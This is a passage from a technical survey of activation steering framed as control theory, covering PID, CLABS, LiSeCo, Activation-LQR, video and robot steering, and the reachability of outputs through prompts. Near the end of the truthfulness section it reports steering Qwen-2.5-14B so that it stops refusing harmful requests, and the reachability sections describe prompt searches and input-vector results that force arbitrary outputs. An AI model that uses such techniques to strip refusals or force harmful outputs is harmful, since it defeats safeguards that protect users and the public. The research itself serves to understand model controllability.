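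Varying the gains on Gemma2-2B gave results consistent with the theory. Toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then leveled off, and a small derivative gain prevented the damage that large values of Ki otherwise caused. The method also works on images. In FLUX.1-schnell, a fast diffusion model, PID vectors produced a stronger cyberpunk or steampunk look than Mean-AcT at medium strengths, but the images matched the prompt slightly less well.

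### Feedback while computing the vectors, none while using them

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that PID steering computes its control signals offline, which makes it effectively open-loop. It does run open-loop, because the developer computes u(1), u(2) and so on from the training texts, and the software then adds these same vectors for every prompt without checking that prompt's activations.

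The sequential procedure does use feedback while the developer computes the vectors. It measures how the steered network processes the training texts, so each vector corrects errors left by earlier ones. This works well for calibrating a fixed input to a nonlinear network, but it doesn't correct for differences between prompts. In the scalar example, suppose a new prompt starts with an error 1 unit larger than the training average. With precomputed vectors, this extra error shrinks only at the network's own rate, and 0.35 units remain after ten layers. A controller that measured the new prompt's error and applied the same proportional gain would leave 0.0003 units.

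Prompts that need no steering still receive it at full strength. This probably explains part of the rise in Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity from 13.98 to 15.22, since most Wikipedia sentences are already harmless.

The stability results therefore concern the average error over the training texts. That average can be zero even when the activations for individual texts miss the target in opposite directions. Zero error on an individual text means only that its activations match the average for harmless text. Skifstad and colleagues' own controller measures each prompt's activations as it runs and uses gains computed from the layers' Jacobians.

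### Feedback over tokens

Steering across tokens gives a controller many more time steps than steering across layers, and the controller can observe the text as it grows. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide when to steer. It fixes the direction and strength of steering, steers only at layer 16, and uses a gate to select which tokens to steer within a budget, such as half of all tokens.

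They build the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They take the ten features that best distinguish the target texts from neutral ones and add up their directions. They define an activation's alignment as its component along the resulting direction, signed so that higher means closer to the desired behavior.

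The simpler of their two gates, CFP, steers every token whose alignment is below a threshold. The other, CLABS, has a memory. It expresses alignment as s(t), in standard deviations from its usual value, and compares this with a target s*. The error is e(t) = s* − s(t), and ē(t) is a running average of the error over roughly the last five tokens. CLABS steers the token with probability

p(t) = p0 + κp e(t) + κi ē(t),

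cut off at 0 and 1. The experiments used κp = 1, κi = 0.2 and s* = 0.75, and set p0 so that the gate met its budget. A token half a standard deviation below the target adds 0.5 to the probability, and if recent tokens were equally far behind, they add another 0.1. This is closed-loop control of each individual text.

For the stability analysis, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a linear response:

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) b + g m(t) + noise.

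Here φ is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, b is the level without steering, m(t) is 1 if the gate steers the token and 0 otherwise, and g is the effect of steering one token. With β as the weight of the newest error in the running average, they prove that the loop is stable if

0 ≤ φ − gκp < 1 and gκi < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκp)/β.

The average error then converges geometrically to a fixed value, usually not zero, and the error's variance stays bounded, including the part caused by random token sampling. Because the running average discounts old errors, in the long run it equals the error itself and acts as extra proportional gain. With φ = 0.6, g = 0.4, b = 0 and p0 = 0, the memory term reduces the remaining error from 0.375 to 0.341. For a fixed p0 and the gains used in the experiments, the memory term can't reduce the remaining error by more than a sixth.

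Eshraghi and colleagues describe the theorem as a certificate for the linear approximation, not a worst-case guarantee for real decoding. The theorem also assumes that p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1. This looks doubtful at their settings, because with κp = 1 a change of one standard deviation in alignment moves p(t) across its full range. If alignment is normally distributed with its usual spread and p(t) is centered on 0.5, p(t) is cut off at 0 or 1 for about six tokens in ten.

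The linear response is also a rough fit because a push at layer 16 changes only later layers, so it can affect the next token's alignment at layer 16 only by changing which word the model writes. The main tests used a temperature of 0.1, so a push usually either changes the word or has no effect on later readings. One advantage is that the feedback responds to the text and not to the vector just added.

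The linear model also can't explain why choosing tokens carefully would help. In that model every steered token has the same effect, so any gate with the same budget reaches the same average alignment, as Eshraghi and colleagues point out. The evidence that the choice matters comes from the experiments. These used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with toxicity reduction, fear and sadness as targets. At the smallest budgets, the two new gates changed the text's classifier score two to three times as much as random gating did. An ablation on toxicity in Gemma, with half the tokens steered, separated the parts of CLABS:

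| Gate | Toxicity reduction | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Random (open-loop) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Memory term only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Proportional term only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Feedback doubled the effect of random steering and damaged the text less. Most of the gain came from the proportional term. The memory term added 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs.

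On ordinary instructions, steering every token against toxicity raised Gemma's perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, while steering half the tokens with CLABS raised it only to 23.9. In comparisons judged by one model, GPT-5 mini, CLABS replies beat unsteered ones 56% of the time, and replies from the memoryless CFP beat them 57% of the time. When the target was fear, the CLABS win rate fell to 45%, which is unsurprising because frightened answers don't suit ordinary questions.

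Memory of past error may matter more when weak inputs have no effect. *Closing the Loop*, a study of a music-generating transformer, describes a steering method that keeps only the strongest features of each activation. A weak push falls below the cutoff and is removed, so the method can't make gradual changes. A PID controller running over the generated tokens accumulates the error until the push is strong enough to exceed the cutoff. The controller allowed smooth changes in pitch and note duration and lowered the Fréchet Music Distance, the musical counterpart of FID, by 5% compared with a fixed push.

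### Robots that measure the result

When a controller steers a text model, its error is only a stand-in for what the developer cares about, whereas a robot can measure the outcome directly. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces tokens that encode the robot's movements. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) steers OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, to make the robot lift its arm higher or move it faster.

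Babu and colleagues select ten neurons whose output directions match words such as "up" and "forward". The existing open-loop method sets these neurons to a constant value. Their method instead measures the arm's height or speed at every time step, and a PID controller uses the gap between the measurement and the target to set the neurons within a range of 0 to 20. The targets are twice the starting height and a speed of 30 cm/s. For each task, they also train a second controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for both steering and completing the task.

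Averages over the four task groups of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, look good at first:

| Controller | Task success, height steering | Task success, speed steering | Average speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Constant value of 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| PID | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 76.1% | 14.2 |

The feedback controllers kept the robot working where the strong constant setting ruined its performance, but they barely changed its speed or height. Average speed stayed at 14 cm/s against a target of 30 cm/s, and average height changed by less than a centimeter. Feedback can't make up for an input that has little influence on the outcome, and on these tasks even the strong constant setting failed to raise the average height or speed. The learned controller's higher success rate is less surprising because its training rewarded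 success on each task, while the unsteered model had no such extra training.

Results were more encouraging on simulated pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s while success rose from 40% to 48.9%, and PID reached 18.9 cm/s with 45.8% success. The constant setting was the fastest, at 25.2 cm/s, but completed only 14.9% of the tasks. The neurons did influence speed in these tasks, and feedback limited the increase so that the robot kept working.

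## Optimal control of activations: linear constraints and linear models

A PID controller needs no model of the network, but someone has to tune its gains by trial and error, and it does nothing to keep the intervention small. Optimal control penalizes large inputs. LiSeCo and Activation-LQR both apply it to activations using linear mathematics. LiSeCo sets a hard limit on a probe's score and solves the problem for each layer separately. Activation-LQR sets a target and uses a linear model of the layers to account for how each intervention affects later layers.

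### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, train one probe per layer on labeled sentences. The probe computes

f(x) = ν(W·x),

where x is the activation, W a list of weights and ν an increasing function, usually the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. The user picks a range of allowed scores, such as a toxicity probability of at most 0.005. Because ν is increasing, a limit p on the probability is also a limit c on W·x, with c = ln(p/(1−p)) for the sigmoid. The allowed region is therefore everything on one side of a flat plane, or between two parallel planes if the range has both a lower and an upper limit.

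If the activation is already in the region, LiSeCo does nothing. Otherwise it adds the smallest vector θ that brings W·(x + θ) to c. Any part of θ perpendicular to W would add length without changing the score, so θ must be a multiple of W, say sW. Solving W·x + s|W|² = c for s gives

θ = (c − W·x) W / |W|².

This is a projection, which moves the activation to the nearest point of the region. For example, if W = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and the threshold is zero (a probability of 0.5), then W·x = 7 and |W|² = 25, so θ = −(7/25)(3, 4) = (−0.84, −1.12). The new activation is (0.16, −0.12), and its score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. With the stricter probability limit of 0.005, the threshold c is about −5.3 and the change is about 1.8 times as long.

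The correction costs one dot product and one addition per layer.

### What solving each layer alone leaves out

Cheng and Amo Alonso start from a larger problem, minimizing the sum of |θ|² over all controlled layers subject to two constraints. Every layer's score must stay in range, and the activations must follow the network's dynamics, under which each layer's input is the previous layer's output plus the intervention. Solving this exactly would mean working backwards through highly nonlinear layers for every token, so they drop the dynamics constraint.

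LiSeCo ignores how later layers will change the activation, so it can use more effort than necessary. Suppose the score starts at 2 at one layer, the next layer doubles it, and the limit is 1 at both layers. LiSeCo subtracts 1, the next layer doubles the result to 2, and LiSeCo subtracts 1 again, for a total squared effort of 2. A planner that accounted for the doubling could meet both limits by subtracting 1.2 and then 0.6, for a total of 1.8. LiSeCo still keeps the score within the limit at each layer because it corrects whatever activation arrives, so its guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works.

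### Steering and control

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which pushes a model towards an outcome without guaranteeing it, from control, which provably enforces a stated constraint. Activation Addition is an example of steering. By these definitions, LiSeCo controls a model's activations but only steers its text. They acknowledge this and call control of a model's behavior an open problem.

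The experiments controlled toxicity, negative sentiment and English-to-Spanish switching in Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In the middle layers, the probes classified held-out sentences with about 90% accuracy for toxicity, above 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. The controller acted from about the eighth layer onward. The target ranges were narrow and placed at points from near 0 to near 1, and the probe scores landed in the chosen range in every setting. This mainly confirms that the code works, since the formula places the scores in that range.

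The generated text matched the probe's readings less exactly. Lower targets produced fewer toxic, negative or English continuations in all three models, but a target of 0.3 does not make 30% of continuations toxic. For toxicity and sentiment, even the most extreme targets did not remove the attribute completely. Only the language task covered the full range. Cheng and Amo Alonso conclude that a linear change cannot always exactly set an attribute that a linear probe can read.

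LiSeCo's effect depended on which layers it controlled. When it controlled only the last layer in the Spanish task, a language classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.40 to 0.45 of being Spanish. Controlling the last two-thirds of the layers raised this to between 0.92 and 0.99. Controlling every layer worked about as well, but roughly doubled the perplexity of Llama's text and more than tripled that of Mistral's. Controlling only the last layer probably worked poorly because the direction that best predicts the language there is not the one that most affects the next word. Changes made earlier pass through more layers that can act on them.

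LiSeCo reduced toxicity about as well as competing methods and kept the text natural, partly because it leaves acceptable activations alone. It worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute, and sometimes needed several tokens to take effect. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) examines the language task in more detail.

### Where the guarantee stops

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested the Spanish controller on kinds of text that were not in the probes' training data, using 100 English prompts of each kind. The table gives the classifier's average probability that the output was Spanish.

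| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead. Some of the drop on code may come from the classifier, because a program with Spanish comments still contains English keywords, but that can't explain the drop on parliamentary speeches.

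The projection formula is valid for any input, although Cheng and Amo Alonso describe their guarantees as holding for data like the training data. Gemma's probe scores must therefore have been in the Spanish range even while the model generated Portuguese, so the scores did not match the language of the text.

They give a sufficient condition for that link. It requires

f(x) = a(rest of the network applied to x) for every activation x,

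where a is the function that scores the finished output. In other words, the probe must predict exactly what score the output will get, from every possible activation. No real probe comes close. The remaining layers are nonlinear, while the probe sees only one direction. A single pass through them produces one token, while toxicity belongs to a whole passage. The condition also has to hold for activations that the controller has just moved, and the probe learned only from unmoved ones. Cheng and Amo Alonso call the assumption strong and say that it rarely holds in practice.

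### Several constraints at once

A developer may want to limit violence, fraud and hate speech together, with one linear constraint for each. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safe set as a polytope, the region where several linear inequalities all hold. Training fits all of the polytope's flat faces to labeled examples. According to *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), which builds on this work, the polytope can detect and steer unsafe outputs. Individual faces specialized in different kinds of harm, even without category labels during training.

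The nearest safe point is harder to find with several constraints, because satisfying one can violate another. Suppose the safe set requires x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ x₁, and the activation is (1, 2). Projecting onto the first constraint gives (0, 2), and projecting that point onto the second gives (1, 1), which violates the first again. The nearest point that satisfies both is the corner (0, 0), and finding it requires solving a small optimization problem instead of applying a formula.

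Safe sets may also need curved boundaries instead of flat faces, and barrier functions can handle these. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* raises this possibility, but in its experiments the learned constraints converged to two planes in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder. This suggests that a few flat boundaries may be enough for that classification task.

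### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from 1960, restores the part that LiSeCo drops. It assumes linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, which makes the exact plan easy to compute. With one number per layer, the error z follows

z(k+1) = a z(k) + u(k),

and the controller minimizes the total of q z² + r u² over the layers, plus a final cost on the last error.

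As with controlled decoding, we can solve this backwards. Suppose the lowest possible cost from layer k+1 onward is S z². At layer k, the controller then minimizes r u² + S(a z + u)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −K z, with K = a S/(S + r),

and the lowest cost from layer k onward is again a multiple of z², with

S(new) = q + a² S r/(S + r).

This update is the Riccati recursion. For real activations, a, S and K become matrices, but the steps are the same.

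Take two layers with slope 1.2, a control weight r of 1, a final weight of 1 and no cost on the error in between (q = 0). At the second layer, S = 1 and the gain is 1.2/2 = 0.60. The recursion then gives S = 1.44/2 = 0.72, so the gain at the first layer is 1.2 × 0.72/1.72, or about 0.50. Starting from an error of 1:

| | Error before the layer | Input | Error after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.70 |
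| Second layer | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.42 |

Without control, the error would grow to 1.44. The first input is 1.2 times as large as the second because the second layer amplifies the first input's effect by that factor. If the intermediate error also has a weight of 1, the first gain rises to 0.76 and the second stays at 0.60.

The controller leaves an error of 0.42 because, under these weights, removing it would increase the effort penalty by more than it would reduce the error penalty. LQR therefore trades off error against effort instead of enforcing a hard limit as LiSeCo does.

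### Activation-LQR

Skifstad and colleagues apply LQR to the layers of a language model. The preparation has three steps:

1. Compute a steering vector for each layer from harmless and toxic prompts. Its length is μ(k), and v(k) is the vector of length 1 in the same direction.
2. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average harmless activation. This is the linear model of the layer.
3. Run the Riccati recursion backwards to get a gain matrix K(k) for each layer.

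During generation, the controller measures the *feature strength* v(k)·z(k), which is how far the activation z(k) extends in the harmless direction. It then adds

u(k) = [λμ(k) − v(k)·z(k)] K(k) v(k)

to the layer's output, where λ sets the target strength. This input differs from LiSeCo's in what happens past the target. LiSeCo stops once the score is in range, while this formula changes sign and pushes an activation that is "too harmless" back towards the toxic side.

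The controller slows generation on Llama-3-8B from 47 to 34 tokens per second, and its gain matrices use 2 GB of memory. Most of this overhead looks avoidable, since K(k) and v(k) are both fixed and the software could store their product as a single vector per layer.

The plan covers one pass through the layers and ignores later tokens. The controller repeats this process for each new token, so it limits the effort per token but not the total over the whole text.

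### Is one linear model enough?

Skifstad and colleagues compute the Jacobians once and use them for every prompt, which works only if each layer behaves similarly across prompts. To check this, they computed 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Scores were about 0.8 in early and late layers. In middle layers they were around 0.5, even for prompts on the same topic.

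However, this score is weak evidence because it compares the main directions of the layers' outputs and the strength of each direction, but not which inputs produce them. A matrix and its negative would score 1, although they push activations in opposite directions.

Their theorem bounds the tracking error, the distance between the activation and a reference path through the layers. In simplified form, with one number per layer, the bound follows

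e(k+1) ≤ c e(k) + m + (L/2) e(k)².

Here c is the factor by which the controlled linear model shrinks or grows an error. The mismatch m arises because the average of many activation paths is not a path the network would follow. L measures the layer's curvature, which the linear model ignores. The squared term makes this a local result. For example, with c = 0.6, m = 0 and L = 0.5, the bound shrinks if the error starts below 1.6 and grows if it starts above that.

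Nobody knows the true L for a transformer layer, so Skifstad and colleagues estimated it. They sampled reference paths, made the model track them from random prompts, measured how far each layer deviated from its linear approximation, and took the largest L they observed. With these constants, the bound held at every layer in ten test runs. This is a useful check, but it doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for new prompts, because the true L may be larger than any value in the sample. They mention statistical methods that could give an upper limit on L with a stated probability. The bound became looser on Japanese and jailbreak prompts, though the actual tracking error remained stable.

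The theorem also assumes that the controller corrects the whole deviation from the reference path, as it did in the ten test runs, whereas the steering controller corrects only the component along v(k). That choice is sensible, because correcting the whole deviation would pull every activation towards the average harmless one, including the parts that carry the prompt's meaning. But deviations in other directions can then affect the feature at later layers. Suppose each layer leaves deviations unchanged except that it adds half of the deviation in one other direction to the feature. With a gain of 0.5, a controller that corrects both would remove the feature error over successive layers. One that corrects only the feature would be left with an error as large as the other deviation.

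### Toxicity results

The tests used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, repeated five times. Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that measures the feature strength during generation, which helps separate the benefit of live feedback from the benefit of LQR. ODESteer is a competing method based on barrier functions. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, followed by the perplexity of the generated text.

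| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16% / 9.0 | 5.14% / 6.7 | 3.26% / 8.3 |
| Activation Addition | 1.10% / 11.4 | 0.56% / 12.6 | 0.16% / 10.8 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50% / 8.7 | 0.72% / 7.9 | 3.64% / 10.0 |
| PID, precomputed | 0.86% / 8.2 | 0.70% / 7.6 | 3.52% / 9.0 |
| PID, live feedback | 0.80% / 11.7 | 0.66% / 8.1 | 0.60% / 8.2 |
| ODESteer | 0.58% / 11.6 | 0.70% / 8.7 | 0.68% / 10.8 |
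| Activation-LQR | 0.18% / 12.3 | 0.12% / 8.4 | 0.12% / 9.0 |

Activation-LQR produced the least toxic output on all three models. Activation Addition nearly matched it on Qwen but lowered that model's MMLU score from 79 to 61, while Activation-LQR left it at 79.

Precomputed PID steering had no measurable effect on Qwen's toxicity, which went from 3.26% to 3.52%, a difference well within the noise. Mean-AcT had no measurable effect either. PID with live feedback reduced toxicity to 0.60%, which suggests that feedback matters more here than the choice between PID and LQR. However, the two PID methods also define their targets differently. On Gemma, precomputed PID did worse than Mean-AcT, the reverse of their order in the PID paper's tests. Skifstad and colleagues tuned all the methods themselves, so some of these differences may reflect tuning.

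They describe the reduction as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold. Their tables show a wider range, from 110-fold on Llama-3.2-1B to 5-fold on Llama-3.1-70B, where 1.12% of continuations were still toxic. Perplexity also increased considerably on some models, by 37% on Gemma-2-2B and by more than 100% on Qwen-2.5-3B.

A separate test on highly toxic prompts compared LQR with live-feedback PID at different values of λ. PID reduced toxicity more at low λ, but on most models its text became incoherent at λ = 2, while LQR's mostly remained readable even at 2.5. However, the same λ doesn't produce the same amount of steering in both methods, because LQR stops short of its target by design. Comparing settings with similar toxicity is fairer, and the results are mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, PID at λ = 1.5 had lower toxicity than LQR at 2.5 (0.4% against 1.0%) and slightly more varied text. On Llama-3-8B,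 LQR at 2.5 did better than PID at 1 on both measures.

Skifstad and colleagues criticize LiSeCo for ignoring how changes carry over to later layers, but the comparison leaves it out, so we can't tell how much planning ahead improves on a simple projection.

### Truthfulness and refusals

Skifstad and colleagues also steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by saying nothing.

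| Model | Truthful × informative, unsteered | With Activation-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | With Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 75.4 |

The gains are large, but both Qwen models lost about seven points on general knowledge. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer reached 71.6 and lost less than one point, which many users would prefer. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the steering directions came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which contains the same questions as the version used for testing. The other steering methods that learn from contrasting examples had the same advantage, so this affects the size of the gains more than the ranking.

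The same controller can make a model less safe. When Skifstad and colleagues steered Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct away from refusing harmful requests, refusals fell from 97% to zero, but the model complied with only 69% of the requests. Its other replies were harmless and avoided the question. Steering every token position, instead of only the last one, raised compliance to 97%. As with LiSeCo's probes, moving the measured feature to its target did not by itself produce the associated behavior.

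### Video models and robots

Video models are too large for this method as it stands. In *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculate that a short clip in the video model Wan 2.1-14B has about 88 million activation values per layer. A single Jacobian would have 88 million rows and 88 million columns and take over 30 petabytes to store.

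They therefore compare activations for pairs of prompts with and without the unwanted content, find the few directions in which the pairs differ most, and run LQR on those directions alone. Software can compute the small Jacobian without building the large one. The plan runs through all the layers of one denoising step and into the next, so it covers two of the clocks at once. In their tests, the method produced fewer unsafe videos than competing methods while preserving visual quality and fidelity to the prompt. The reduced model omits everything outside the chosen directions, so it depends on the prompt pairs to reveal the directions that matter.

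*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar controller to world action models, which predict future video along with a robot's movements. These models often fail when the camera moves, the gripper starts in a different place or the images are noisy. The controller pushes the activations towards those seen under normal conditions. The table shows average success rates on simulated household tasks.

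| Model and changed condition | Unsteered | Fixed vector | LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy, camera angle | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy, gripper position | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy, image noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT, gripper position | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT, image noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA, camera angle | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
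| LingBot-VA, gripper position | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| LingBot-VA, image noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

Steering clearly helped against image noise on Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT. On Cosmos-Policy, the fixed vector did better than LQR, possibly because noise shifts the activations in such a consistent direction that feedback adds little. But the differences between the two methods on that model are all less than two standard errors, so their ranking is uncertain.

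On LingBot-VA, LQR made little difference and the fixed vector often did harm. Hong and colleagues had predicted that steering would be weak on this model, based on a test they ran beforehand. The test measured how well a plane could separate activations under normal conditions from those under changed conditions, using only the three directions along which activations varied most. Separation was good in the other two models and poor in LingBot-VA. Across tasks and models, steering tended to help more where separation was better. A developer can run this test before building a controller, though good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

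## Which outputs an input can reach: controllability of generative models

A controller can only steer a model to outputs that some input can produce. In the LIBERO robot tests, feedback barely changed the arm's speed because the chosen neurons had little influence on it. Before designing a controller, control engineers look for such limits by working out the reachable set. Most research on reachable sets for generative models treats the prompt as the control input.

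### Reachable sets for prompts

The reachable set of a starting text, such as the opening of a document, contains every output that the model writes when a user adds some prompt of at most k tokens to that text. A model is controllable on a set of outputs if such prompts can produce all of them from every starting text. For example, with two starting texts, if prompts can produce A, B and C from one but only B, C and D from the other, the model is controllable on B and C.

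Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so a model sampled at ordinary temperatures could write any text after any prompt. To define reachability, researchers therefore either assume greedy decoding or count an output as reachable only if its probability exceeds a threshold.

For safety, a model should let users reach useful outputs but not harmful ones. A hostile user could make a model that was controllable on all outputs write anything. One successful prompt proves that an output is reachable, but proving that it is unreachable means ruling out every prompt. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens.

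### Controllability over meanings

Soatto and colleagues ask whether a user can steer a model to any *meaning* with probability close to 1. They analyze "well-trained" models, in which only meaningful sentences have a probability above some threshold. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from text on the internet. This definition of "well-trained" is loose because it allows any threshold. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability qualifies if the threshold is high enough that no sentence exceeds it.

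The theorems describe a conversation in which the user and the model take turns writing one token each. Their sufficient condition for controllability is that, with all other tokens fixed, each possible output comes from exactly one choice of a single earlier token. Real models don't meet this condition. If the output is the next word, replacing "big" with "large" may leave it unchanged, so two inputs give the same output. If the output is the full vector of token scores, changing one token can't produce every possible vector because the vocabulary is finite.

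Soatto and colleagues avoid this problem by analyzing meanings instead of tokens. They postulate that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one-to-one, so that a user can find a prompt for any target meaning. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. They call it the "most fragile element" of their analysis and say that it can't be tested with current means.

The experiments test whether language models can judge meaning. On a helpfulness dataset, for example, Vicuna-13B picked the reply people preferred 63.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for always giving the same answer and 71.4% for a trained reward model. These results support using a language model to score sentences, but they don't show that prompts can reach every meaning.

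### Forcing the next token

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what a prompt can do to one attention layer. For each token, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors, some from the starting text and some from the prompt. Suppose that the weights of the starting text's tokens add up to g before normalization, that each prompt token has a weight of at most b, and that its vector has a length of at most c. Without a prompt, part of the layer's output may be perpendicular to the target. The prompt has to cancel that part, so the target is unreachable if

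(length of the perpendicular part) > k b c / g.

With g = 20, b = 2 and c = 3, each prompt token can cancel at most 0.3. If the perpendicular part has length 1.5, no prompt of fewer than five tokens can reach the target.

The bound is correct but probably very loose for real models, because b grows exponentially with the sizes of the weight matrices and token vectors. If the exponent is 10, b is about 22,000, and the bound rules out very little. The bound also covers only one layer, and this work does not extend it to a finished text. The bound rules out fewer targets as the factor k grows. Nosrati and colleagues take this as a sign that longer prompts expand the layer's reach, but the formula does not show that the layer can reach the targets that are no longer ruled out.

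In their experiments, Bhargava and colleagues instead searched for prompts that make a model produce a target token. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, placed a prompt of up to ten tokens before each one, and checked whether the model's most likely next token was the target. They tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, all from 2023.

| Target token | Falcon-7B | All three models |
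|---|---|---|
| The word that really came next | 97.16% reached | Over 97% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | At least 89.39% | Over 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the probability ranking | 46.43% | – |

In the last test, the prompt length needed to reach a token hardly depended on how unlikely the token was at first. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A developer therefore can't assume an output is unreachable just because the model normally gives it a tiny probability.

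These rates are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no working prompt exists. They also cover only a single output token, and a complete harmful answer is much longer. A model that decodes greedily gives only one output per prompt, so ten-token prompts can reach at most about one in 65,000 of all possible eleven-token outputs. This limit doesn't show that harmful outputs are unreachable, because nearly all possible outputs are gibberish and the harmful ones may all be among the reachable few.

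### Inputs that are not words

The limits are much weaker for someone who can set the network's input vectors directly. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that a standard transformer can then produce any vectors at its last layer, however it was trained.

The proof uses layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a bounded length before a layer processes it, so the layer's update is also bounded. Suppose the state is one number x and the layer outputs x plus an update between −1 and 1. Then x = 9 gives an output of at most 10, and x = 11 gives at least 10. The output changes continuously with x, so some x from 9 to 11 gives exactly 10. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to vectors, and the result still holds when layers are stacked.

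Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published long after the model was trained. They also prove that a diffusion model with a deterministic sampler can produce any image from some starting noise. That noise may be so unusual that random sampling would practically never draw it.

Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to prompts. Tokens correspond to a finite set of input vectors, and the vectors that produce a given output will usually lie between them. The theorems matter more for open models, whose users can change the input vectors as they like. The theorems also don't provide an efficient way to find the right input.

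### Estimating the reachable set by sampling

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, treat the model as a black box and measure one property of its output, such as the formality of a text or the number of objects in an image. They divide the possible measurements into N bins and estimate which bins the model can reach:

1. Choose a starting text and a distribution of prompts.
2. Draw m prompts at random, run the conversation for a fixed number of turns, and measure each output.
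3. Count every bin that contains a measurement as reachable, with a small tolerance for continuous measurements.
4. Repeat this for many starting texts and keep only the bins reached from all of them. This is the estimated controllable set.

The guarantee follows from elementary probability. If an outcome has probability p, then m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. For p = 1% and m = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. With several bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most the sum of the separate chances. So if

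N (1 − p)^m ≤ δ,

the sample finds every bin of probability p or more with confidence at least 1 − δ. Ten bins, p = 5% and 95% confidence require 104 draws, while lowering p to 1% raises this to 528. The result needs no assumptions about the network. A similar argument gives the number of starting texts. A bin that is reachable from fewer than 90% of them survives 57 random starting texts with probability below 0.9^57, or about 0.25%.

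The proof for the controllable set has a gap. It assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only bins of probability p or more, but with p = 5%, a hundred draws will usually also include one from a bin of probability 4%. The argument works if "reachable" means that some prompt in the distribution produces the result, rather than that at least 5% of prompts do.

One of the paper's worked examples also uses too few samples. For eight bins, p = 0.1% and 95% confidence, it calls for 2,204 toxicity scores, but the formula requires 5,073. With 2,204, the formula allows an 88% chance of missing a bin.

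### How controllable current models are

Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for texts with particular properties. The prompt included five examples, and an automatic message reported the error after each wrong answer, for up to five turns. This table gives the share of requested values in the estimated controllable set.

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
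|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not all | 100% | 100% |
| An even or odd number | Not all | 100% | Not all |
| Length of 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% | Less than 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

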